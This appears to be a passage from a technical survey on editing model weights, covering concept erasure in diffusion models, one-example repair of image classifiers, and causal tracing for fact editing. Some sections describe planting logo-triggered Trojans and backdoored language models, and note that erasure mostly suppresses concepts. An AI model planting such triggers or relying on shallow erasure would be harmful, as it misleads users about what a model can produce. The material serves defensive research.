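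These results relied on more data than a single example. In the large test, Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and the learning rate separately for each combination of object and style, using 30% of the redrawn images, some of them from the other classes. They excluded any setting that reduced overall accuracy by more than 0.25%. The snow and iPod tests reused settings that had worked well in the large test. The comparison with fine-tuning is fair because both methods had this advantage, but an engineer with only one pair of images would have to guess which layer to edit.

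The network's design also limits the choice of which layer to edit. In a ResNet, another common type of convolutional network, a skip connection adds each block's input to its output, which can weaken an edit made inside the block. They therefore edited only the last layer of each block.

### Editing the layers that take in a prompt

Text-to-image diffusion models have since displaced GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture emerges. In Stable Diffusion, the model used in most editing experiments, a network called a U-Net removes the noise, and a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector $c$. The prompt influences the picture through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, each of which multiplies $c$ by two matrices. The product $W_k c$ determines where in the picture the token applies, and $W_v c$ determines what the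 layer adds there.

In the literature on attention, these two products are called the key and the value. Those names are confusing here because, in the lookup-table sense, the key is the text vector $c$, and each matrix holds its own value for it.

These matrices suit closed-form editing, in which a formula gives the new weights without training. They multiply the text vector $c$ directly, so the least-squares solution applies exactly. The encoder computes $c$ from the prompt alone, so $c$ is the same at every denoising step and for every starting noise. If "a pack of roses" should produce blue roses, the engineer computes the target by encoding "a pack of blue roses" and multiplying the resulting vector by the original matrix.

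The roses come from TIME, a method that Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov published in 2023. As Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe it, TIME chooses the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - W_{\text{old}}\,c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_{\text{old}}\|^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the text vector to change and $c_i^*$ the one whose effect it should have. The solution is the batch update with $\lambda I$ in place of the statistics of the stored keys. For a single edit, the factor $\alpha$ that scales the residual for another text vector $c'$ is therefore

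$$\alpha(c') = \frac{c^\top c'}{\lambda + c^\top c}.$$

The more similar two prompts are, the more an edit to one affects the other. For example, Gandikota and colleagues say an edit that makes doctors female might also make teachers female.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) lets the engineer list concepts to preserve and adds their text vectors to the formula as stored keys. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes the usual version, which also keeps a term like $\lambda I$. Suppose the vectors for "doctor" and "teacher" have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8, and $\lambda = 0.1$. Under TIME, an edit to "doctor" moves its output 91% of the way to the target and shifts the output for "teacher" in the same direction, by 73% of the full distance. If UCE preserves "teacher", that shift falls to 14%, but "doctor" moves only 81% of the way.

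The choice of target determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues give the artist's name the value for "art". To reduce nudity, they use the value for an empty prompt. To balance the sexes in pictures of a profession, they add small amounts of the vectors for "male" and "female", count the men and women in new images, and adjust until the ratio is right. For 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME, on a scale where 1 means that everyone is the same sex.

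They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and generated 500 images per class. A separate classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of its images, down from 78.2%. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. With ESD-u, a fine-tuning method, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, and accuracy on the other classes fell to 63.2%. But this is an easy test of locality, because the ten classes, which include a French horn, a golf ball and a fish, have so little in common.

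UCE also degrades image quality when it erases too many artists at once. Gandikota and colleagues erased varying numbers of artists from a set of 1,000 and preserved the rest. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). FID was 14.5 before editing, 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500. A later method, EMCID, handles more than 1,000 simultaneous changes, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), but it adds a training stage to the closed-form update.

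### Where a diffusion model holds styles and objects

UCE changes the cross-attention matrices because they are convenient to edit. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to investigate whether these matrices also contain the model's knowledge of a style. They added noise to the vector for "Van Gogh" in a prompt, so that Stable Diffusion no longer generated images in his style. Then they restored one layer at a time to its clean activations, at every denoising step, and measured how well the image matched the original prompt.

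In the U-Net, many layers could bring the style back, and different layers mattered for styles, objects, colours and actions. Restoring the first self-attention layer, for instance, brought back the style but not the objects. Most cross-attention layers had little effect. In the text encoder, by contrast, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject mattered for all four attributes.

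That single state was practical to edit because a closed-form change to the layer's output matrix took less than a second, about a thousand times faster than fine-tuning methods. One edit updated the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The similarity between the model's pictures of the president and a caption naming Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while their similarity to a caption naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Editing any of the encoder's eleven later self-attention layers did not have the intended effect, so tracing had identified the right layer.

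A year later, in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that this result did not extend to newer models. SD-XL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, combines two text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses a different encoder called T5. Using tracing, they found no single decisive state in the encoders of either model.

LocoGen tests which cross-attention layers in an image generator control a feature such as style. Most of the layers receive the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few neighbouring layers receive a version without the artist. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. Two adjacent layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and three to five out of 70 were enough in SD-XL. Five people judged 132 pairs of images and confirmed the change in 92.6% of cases. Closed-form edits to these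 layers removed styles and updated facts in four of the five models.

DeepFloyd was the exception. Its controlling layers varied with the prompt, starting at layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president, and edits there failed. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to T5, in which each token can take up information from the whole prompt, so changing the subject's last token isn't enough. This can only be part of the reason, because tokens after the subject can also take up information from it in the other encoders.

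The two tests give different results for cross-attention because they measure different things. Tracing tests whether a layer can restore a style on its own, while LocoGen tests which layers are necessary for the style. Both results make sense if words affect the image through cross-attention, while the ability to produce Van Gogh's style is spread through the rest of the U-Net. If so, a closed-form edit disconnects the name from the style but leaves the model able to produce it.

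### Side effects and incomplete erasure

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested erasure more severely than the original experiments had. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench from more than 100 concepts, grouping each target with others that resemble it or often appear with it. They erased the target from Stable Diffusion with each of five methods and generated ten images for each of at least ten prompts per concept. They then used CLIP to check whether the images matched their prompts. The table gives the results for ten objects. When "cat" is erased, for example, the synonyms include "kitten" and the similar objects include tigers. A good method scores low in the first two columns and high in the third.

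| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

UCE, the only one of the five without training, does the least harm to similar objects but also erases the least. Its 41.8% is far above the 2.6% in the earlier test on ten objects. The two figures are not directly comparable because the prompts and classifiers differ, but the gap suggests that the earlier test was too easy. Artistic styles are harder to separate than objects. Recognition of similar artists fell from 69.0% to 22.8% when Receler erased one artist, and to 61.0% when UCE did.

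Automatic scores can miss damage that people notice. After editing a model to erase some concepts, Amara and colleagues asked 11 participants to compare its pictures of other concepts with the original model's. The participants rated the original model's pictures as better overall and less distorted, even when the editing method was UCE.

The second benchmark, SEE, tests whether an erasure extends to everything the erased word covers. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) combined 79 everyday objects from 11 categories with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt.

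Erasing a category had little effect on its members. After "vehicle" was erased, 92% to 95% of images generated from prompts for particular vehicles still showed one, depending on the method, compared with 96% before. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80% for all six methods. This is unsurprising for closed-form methods, because "vehicle" and "car" have different text vectors, and an edit to one carries over to the other only to the extent that the two are similar.

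Erasure also damaged other concepts. CLIP detected the objects that were meant to survive in 92% of the unedited model's images, but in only 53% to 67% after erasure, with UCE at the top of that range. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the target. For example, after any of the methods erased "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair.

Saha and colleagues also found that an erased object's attributes can appear on another object in the image. If the engineer erases "couch" and then asks for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant may be blue. Such transfers occurred in 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

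One remedy is to specify which neighbours the method should protect. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while adding tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of preserved concepts. Images of the neighbours improved, though not to their original quality, and the model gradually began to generate cats again as the list grew. The UCE formula predicts this trade-off. In the doctor and teacher example, protecting one concept kept the other further from its target. In an erasure, falling short of the target means that the concept is not fully removed.

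Erasing related concepts together or in sequence works better. When Saha and colleagues erased the 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another, less of the object remained than when they erased all 63 at once.

These results indicate that closed-form erasure mostly suppresses a concept rather than removing it. The edit changes how the model responds to certain words but leaves the weights of the layers that draw the object unchanged. People can often recover erased content deliberately, including after erasure by methods that train the model. A company that must guarantee that a model cannot produce something therefore can't rely on such an edit alone, although the edit may still make accidental output rarer.

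Both benchmarks use 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, so they provide only indirect evidence about current generators. Some of the methods do not transfer at all. MACE can erase up to 100 concepts, but it depends on the denoising schedule of a diffusion model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) therefore rules it out for autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. UCE needs only linear matrices that take in the prompt, so it works with a wider range of designs, and the paper uses it as a baseline. *Empty SPACE* builds on UCE's formula but applies it repeatedly to obtain a sparse matrix, in which many weights are zero.

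## Correcting a fault from one clean and one corrupted example

The iPod edit used two images of the same object, one with the misleading label and one without. Yang and colleagues based a general repair procedure on such pairs and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The engineer supplies a corrupted image $\tilde{x}$, such as a photograph containing a Trojan's trigger, and a clean version $x$. As in the snow edit, the layer's input for the corrupted image becomes the key $k_*$, and its output for the clean image becomes the value $v_*$.

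The network already produces $v_*$ for the clean image, and its later layers already turn that value into the right class, so this procedure doesn't have to search for a suitable value as ROME does. But if the network misclassifies the clean image too, the edit copies that mistake.

Yang and colleagues apply the procedure to Trojans, spurious correlations and feature leakage, in which the network treats an uninformative part of the image as evidence. Spurious correlations and feature leakage often show up only as a difference in confidence between the two images, so the goal is to close the gap $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ rather than to correct a label.

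### Choosing the layer

When Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, the best layer depended on the dataset and the kind of fault. To compare layers, they consider a small step of size $\eta$ along the rank-one update at layer $l$. The prediction gap $\Delta$ then changes approximately as

$$\Delta(\eta) \approx \Delta(0) - \eta\,G_l.$$

The best layer to edit is the one with the largest $G_l$. Yang and colleagues use attributions to estimate which layer that is, rather than finding it by trying an edit at every layer.

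They use integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in the output among the features that caused it. The software gradually fades the trigger out of the image, moving along $\hat{x}_\alpha = \tilde{x} + \alpha(x - \tilde{x})$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the output is to each feature $h_i$ of layer $l$. The attribution is the average sensitivity times the feature's total change:

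$$M_i^l = \bigl(h_i(x) - h_i(\tilde{x})\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat{x}_\alpha)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Suppose a layer has two features and the rest of the network multiplies them. Their values are $(1,0)$ for the corrupted image and $(3,2)$ for the clean one, so the output rises from 0 to 6. The output's sensitivity to the first feature equals the value of the second, which averages 1 along a straight path between the two points. The first feature rises by 2, so its attribution is $1 \times 2 = 2$. Likewise, the second feature's attribution is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The two attributions add up to the full rise of 6.

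Yang and colleagues argue that the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, which makes layers of different sizes comparable. The total is exact only if the layer's features change in a straight line, as in the example, and the non-linear steps earlier in a network usually prevent that. If a feature is $\max(0, x)$ and the output is the square of that feature, raising $x$ from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the formula gives ½. Yang and colleagues also approximate the integral with only two points, which adds more error.

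In any case, a total that is the same for every layer could not rank them. The ranking comes from combining the attributions with the direction of the update:

$$\hat{G}_l = \bigl\|M^l\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top\bigr\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $M^l$ is a single column, this score is just the length of $M^l$ times the length of $C^{-1}k_*$. The second length depends on the scale of the layer's inputs. If the keys were ten times smaller and the layer's weights ten times larger, the network would give the same outputs, but the layer's score would be ten times as high. Image networks usually normalise their activations, which probably limits this problem. The supplementary material describes a different calculation, which multiplies the attributions by $C^{-1/2}$.

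The score relies on many approximations, so it needs an empirical test. Yang and colleagues took 12 faulty networks with 8 to 16 candidate layers each, edited every layer separately, and ranked the results. The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in nine networks, whereas a random choice would be right in about one. In all 12, the best layer was among the five with the highest scores. The score works much better than chance, although 12 networks is a small sample. In a network with only eight candidate layers, trying each one is practical too.

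Gradient estimates may be least reliable for the inputs that most need a repair. In experiments on language models, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, moved a model's internal state step by step from its value for a clean prompt to its value for a corrupted one. They compared the real change in the output with the change that the gradient predicted. The prediction was accurate a quarter of the way along. At the end of the path, its error was about eight times as large for prompts the model now answered wrongly because of the corruption as for those it still answered correctly. Gradient estimates can still be useful for choosing a layer, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients for that purpose in language models.

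### Edit, measure and repeat

An edit alters the network, so the best layer for the next edit may be a different one. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the search after each edit:

1. Score every layer for the current network and choose the highest.
2. Make a rank-one edit to that layer. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and every ten steps the software projects the change back onto the permitted direction.
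3. Measure the remaining gap between the two images, and the network's accuracy on labelled data.
4. If the total loss of accuracy exceeds a preset budget, discard the latest edit and stop. Otherwise keep it, and stop if the gap is small enough or return to step 1.

The limits on lost accuracy were generous, at three percentage points for Trojans, five for skin lesions and seven for planted spurious correlations. A repair "from one example" needs only one cleaned image, but the engineer must also have labelled images to check accuracy against these limits and ordinary images to compute $C$.

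The method takes little computation. In an earlier preprint, *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues say that each round takes one forward and backward pass plus the inversion of $C$. They say that $C$ stays small because there are few cleaned images, but its size depends on the length of the key. In a ResNet-18 the key has at most 512 numbers, so the inversion is still quick.

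### Planted Trojans

For the main test, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They blended a Firefox logo into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of the ImageNet ones, and relabelled those images as the first class. The attack success rate is the share of images with the logo that the classifier assigns to that class. The table includes A-ClArC, an earlier correction method, for comparison.

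| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10: accuracy / attack success | ImageNet: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 93.67% / 99.94% | 69.05% / 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% / 73.07% | 65.95% / 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% / 13.22% | 68.42% / 21.86% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53% / 6.32% | 67.17% / 8.73% |
| Editing the last layer | 1 | 92.93% / 2.57% | 67.87% / 3.01% |
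| Editing with layer search | 1 | 93.65% / 1.34% | 66.77% / 1.61% |
| Editing with layer search | 20 | 93.61% / 0.26% | 68.84% / 0.12% |

On CIFAR-10, editing with one cleaned image nearly eliminated the Trojan, with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning on the same data was far less effective. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer, but an edit confined to that layer also did much better than fine-tuning, so most of the advantage comes from the form of the update. The layer search adds a smaller improvement.

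On ImageNet, the search with one cleaned image lowered attack success by 1.4 points more than editing the last layer did, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower, which is about 550 more errors on the 50,000 validation images. The stopping rule allows this because any loss within the budget counts as acceptable. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the last-layer edit. With twenty cleaned images, the search no longer had this drawback.

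A second trigger, a phoenix logo, gave a different pattern on ImageNet. The search was better on both measures, with 66.74% accuracy and 6.15% attack success, compared with 66.06% and 15.24% for the last layer. Twenty images reduced attack success to 1.73%. The effect of a single pair therefore depends on the trigger.

Attackers can also vary a trigger's visibility or position. Yang and colleagues trained one network with the logo at four levels of visibility and repaired it with a single image at 50% visibility. Attack success fell from 95.29% to 5.17% at that level, to 6.84% at 30% visibility, and to 7.91% with a fully opaque logo. They trained another network with the logo in the four corners and the centre, then repaired it using a logo in the bottom-right corner. Attack success fell to 6.36% for that corner and to about 9% for the three other positions they report. A rival method that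 removes neurons linked to the trigger left attack success between 27% and 37% across the two tests.

A convolutional layer produces similar keys for the logo wherever it appears, so the result for position is unsurprising. Both networks had also learned every variant of the trigger during training. In the tests, a repair made for one variant worked on the others too, but none of the tests used a differently shaped logo or a trigger that changes from image to image.

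### Shortcuts in classification

To create a spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues added the Firefox logo to 50% of one class's training images in CIFAR-10 and 60% in ImageNet, leaving the labels correct. A classifier that relies on the logo recognises that class more often when the logo is present. On CIFAR-10, this difference was 5.58 percentage points before the repair, 1.86 after an edit with one cleaned image and 0.12 with twenty. On ImageNet, it fell from 10.41 points to 4.17 with one cleaned image and 2.08 with twenty. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the final difference is about one image.

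Fine-tuning with twenty images widened the gap between accuracy with and without the logo on CIFAR-10 to 10.65 points, because accuracy without the logo fell. Another correction method, P-ClArC, reduced the gap to 0.23 points, but the classifier then recognised only about 17% of the images in the class, with or without the logo. A small gap is therefore a good result only if accuracy on clean images remains high.

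BlockMNIST tests feature leakage. Each image contains a handwritten digit and, above or below it, a blank pattern that carries no information about the digit. Attribution maps showed that the classifier still used the pattern. An edit with one cleaned image lowered a leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%. Fine-tuning with twenty images lowered the score to 2.929. Even the best edit left about two thirds of the measured leakage.

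The most realistic test used the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions in the ISIC photograph collection, a fault nobody had planted for the experiment. No clean versions existed, so Yang and colleagues made them by covering the patches in ten images with skin copied from elsewhere in the same picture. Before the edit, the classifier was right on 87.5% of images with patches and 61.5% of those without, a gap of 26 points. Afterwards the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, a gap of 1.5 points. Overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. Editing only the last layer left a gap of 4.5 points, and fine-tuning with the same number of images left a gap of 21 points.

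The edit removed the shortcut but did not make the classifier better at judging lesions. It still misclassified about 39% of the images without patches. Because the patches occur only beside benign lesions, the test also cannot detect the most dangerous error, classifying a malignant lesion as benign because of a patch next to it. Pasting patches onto images of malignant lesions would test for that directly.

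The improvement was smaller on Waterbirds, a test set in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. With ten cleaned images, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 62.90% to 69.18%, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%. Group DRO, a training method designed to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, reached 63.60%.

### What the repair depends on

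Yang and colleagues argue that repairing a fault is safer than adapting a network to new kinds of image, because the corruption was already present in the training data. They first guarantee that $k_*$ is a combination of the stored keys, by defining the stored keys to include $k_*$. As the derivation of the update showed, including it doesn't change the edit. They also guarantee that one pair is enough, but their proof assumes that training has reduced the squared distance between the network's output for the corrupted image and the desired key. The training objective of an ordinary classifier doesn't include this distance. It compares the predicted class with a label, and in a Trojaned network the label for the corrupted image is also wrong.

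The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The corruption may not even need to appear in the training data, because Santurkar and colleagues' snow edit also worked from a single pair. Yang and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation risky. A fault that first appears after training, such as a tint from a new camera, may still be repairable, but neither guarantee covers it.

Most of the faults were also convenient to correct. Yang and colleagues planted the logos themselves, so they had the original of every corrupted image. They chose a visible trigger because it strongly affects predictions. They expect the method to work against stealthier attacks too, but success with a logo doesn't imply this. The same logo produces similar keys in every image, which suits a rank-one update. A trigger that bends each image slightly, or differs from one image to the next, may produce many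 different keys.

In the preprint, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also requires a known fault and both the clean and corrupted versions of an image. They add that the engineer does not need to know exactly which pixels are responsible. This is true if a clean original exists, but for the skin lesions they had to find the patches and cover them by hand. They limit their claims to images, and propose extending the method to other kinds of data and combining it with automatic diagnosis and data cleansing.

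Adding a corruption is often easier than removing one. An engineer who knows the trigger can paste it onto any number of clean photographs, so there is little reason to use only one pair. *AR2* (2025) uses many pairs of clean and corrupted images to train a classifier to attend to the same regions in both versions, which makes the classifier more robust to common corruptions. Single-pair editing is most useful when the corruption comes from the real world and each clean version has to be made by hand.

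### Clean versions of sentences and recordings

For a sentence with a trigger word, the clean version is the same sentence without it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, used such pairs to repair language models with planted backdoors. They averaged the activations over many responses to prompts with the trigger and many without, and took the difference as the backdoor's direction $b$, scaled to length one. The simplest edit removes that direction from everything a layer outputs:

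$$W' = W - b\,(b^\top W).$$

This change is also rank one, but it affects every key, whereas Yang and colleagues choose a new value for one key.

The simple edit also weakened refusals of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions that produce those refusals. In one test on the model Gemma, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues then required the edit to preserve four refusal directions and corrected the remaining drift layer by layer, which reduced the increase to about six points. Across six attacks, the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% on Qwen. Fine-tuning that also used the known trigger left the rate above 29% on both models. The edit worked least well on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, because removing them conflicted with preserving refusals.

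Kim and colleagues start with a known trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes that requirement for models that generate text by filling in masked words. Its method finds the trigger automatically, then uses it to guide a short round of training on 512 ordinary prompts without model answers. Mean attack success fell from 0.95 to 0.01. The repair step fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of making a rank-one edit, but the same search could supply the corrupted example in a pair.

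Comparing the two examples inside the network is harder with text, because deleting a word shifts every later token and the two versions no longer line up. For this reason, Garg and Beck restored clean activations in pretrained models only for prompts with replaced or misspelt words, where the tokens still matched. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over the response. Words also have no intermediate values, so an attribution path has to run through the vectors that represent the tokens. For a classifier that judges film reviews by an actor's name, a suitable clean version would replace the name with another that has the same number of tokens.

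For a recording with an unwanted sound, the best clean version is the same recording before anyone added the sound. If an engineer mixes a beep into clean speech, the two versions line up frame by frame, and the attribution path between them only lowers the beep's volume. A second reading of the sentence would be a poor substitute because its timing and voice would also differ.

Some faults concern how a person speaks, so there is no background sound to remove. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied audio-language models using pairs of recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or with different emotions. They copied the internal state at the answer position from one recording to the other, which avoids aligning the frames. The answers shifted in the expected direction, but the copying generally pushed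 the model towards one answer and did not selectively restore the correct one. Unlike a clean and a corrupted image, both recordings are valid and should receive different answers, so permanently copying the response from one to the other would create a new error.

When the clean recording is unavailable, software may be able to approximate it. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) detects speech that contains a backdoor trigger and purifies it before a speech recogniser processes it. The method leaves the recogniser's weights unchanged, but an engineer could use the purified recording as $x$ and the triggered recording as $\tilde{x}$. The target value would then include any distortion of the speech that purification introduced.

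## Finding where a language model holds a fact

In the image experiments, someone had to mark the horses' heads or cover the coloured patches by hand. Text is already divided into tokens, and a factual sentence usually names its subject, so it is easy to see which tokens make up the subject in "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model also directly outputs a probability for the right continuation, "Seattle". An experimenter can therefore damage only the subject and measure the effect on the answer as a single number.

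### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues built causal tracing on this idea. They run the model three times on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence as usual, and the software stores the state $h_i^l$ (the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$) for every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the subject's token vectors before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the vectors themselves. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.
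3. In the restored run, the subject is noisy again, but the software replaces one state with its clean copy. The later layers then compute their outputs from this mixture.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it brings back:

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{\text{corrupted},\ h_i^l\ \text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

If restoring one state raised "Seattle" from 0.1% to 40.1%, its indirect effect would be 40 percentage points.

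Meng and colleagues averaged this measure over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring last-layer states at the end of the sentence also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

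They then restored the outputs of the MLPs and the attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs in the middle layers but only 1.6 for attention. In another test, they restored a state while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of it. The lowest-layer states therefore seem to matter because the middle MLPs process them.

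Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism to explain these results. By the last token of "Space Needle", the model has processed the whole name. The middle MLPs then add what the model has learned about the building, and attention in higher layers copies the relevant part to the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, which would let an editing method change just one of them.

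### How ROME chooses its key and value

ROME puts the new fact where the average effect is strongest, which is why it reads the key at the last subject token. The key is an average over $N = 50$ short texts $x_j$, each two to ten tokens long, that the model itself generates:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s),$$

where $s$ is the subject. The key contains nothing about the question, so the value must supply the new answer. ROME searches for it with a trial vector $z$ in place of the MLP's output at that token:

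$$v_* = \arg\min_z\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the factual prompt, $o^*$ is the new answer, $P_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place, and $p'$ is the text "Space Needle is a". The first term makes the new answer likely. The second discourages values of $z$ that, in placing the Space Needle in Paris, also turn it into something other than a tower.

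Meng and colleagues checked the tracing results by applying ROME at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and generalisation to reworded prompts peaked at layer 18. On average, the best place to edit was close to where the tracing effect was strongest.

Recent work has refined the search for the value. When an engineer makes many edits, their residuals can point in similar directions and interfere with each other. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, show that the overlap between two rank-one updates, $\delta_a u_a^\top$ and $\delta_b u_b^\top$, is

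$$(\delta_a^\top \delta_b)(u_a^\top u_b).$$

They add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values in $\delta$, which pushes most of its entries towards zero, so two residuals are less likely to share large entries. In batches of 2,000 edits, this improved on MEMIT's usual objective. Even if the overlap is zero, one edit can still shift the layer's output for the other edit's key, though in a different direction from the other edit's residual.

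### Tracing scores barely predict where edits work

Averages can hide large differences between facts. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, many had their strongest effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit (4–9). If a fact is stored in layer 18, editing layer 6 should work badly.

To test this, they edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. They compared the tracing effect at each layer with a rewrite score, the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

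$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}.$$

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the score. The tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

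The first of these percentages is less impressive than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to predict. Other editing methods and tasks left more to predict. The tasks included erasing a fact, strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model had answered when noise was added to the subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

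Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Even there, it added only about three points when the editing method was fine-tuning. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for scores based on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects.

Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped to reveal the role of early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. But they object to using tracing to choose which layer to edit.

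### Why a state can carry a fact without being the best place to change it

Each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of its attention and its MLP to the vector it receives, so the state after any layer is a running total of what the layers up to that point have added. Suppose that layers 10 to 14 each add two points in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris", and that layer 6 adds none. Restoring the state after layer 14 brings back all ten points, although no single layer supplied more than two. An editor could still change the answer at layer 6 by writing a value there that adds 25 points for "Paris". Layers 10 to 14 would still add their ten points for "Seattle", but the 25 points for "Paris" would outweigh them.

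Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to. But they point out, as a problem for this explanation, that later layers respond to what earlier ones have added, so it should matter where the new information enters. In real models, the layers' contributions don't simply add up as they do in the example.

A small experiment fits the idea that an edit outvotes the stored fact rather than replacing it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) converted GPT-2 XL's intermediate states into lists of likely next words. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top word by layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old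 one. The experiment covers one fact in one model, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more general reason why an edit can succeed even when it changes weights that don't store the fact. If one part of a network passes information to a later part, an MLP between them is likely to contain a direction that appears to carry that information, even if the MLP normally isn't involved in passing it on. Changing the activation along this direction changes the model's answer, and a rank-one edit to the weights can have roughly the same effect. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the weights it changed.

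In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached the same conclusion from an experiment on truthfulness. Earlier work had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, as where it represents whether a statement is true. A simple intervention worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for the heads they were editing, 16 random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 random heads they edited one at a time, five matched the effect of fine-tuning the whole model. ROME also optimises its value for the layer it edits, which may be why it works at so many layers.

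### Choosing the location in other ways

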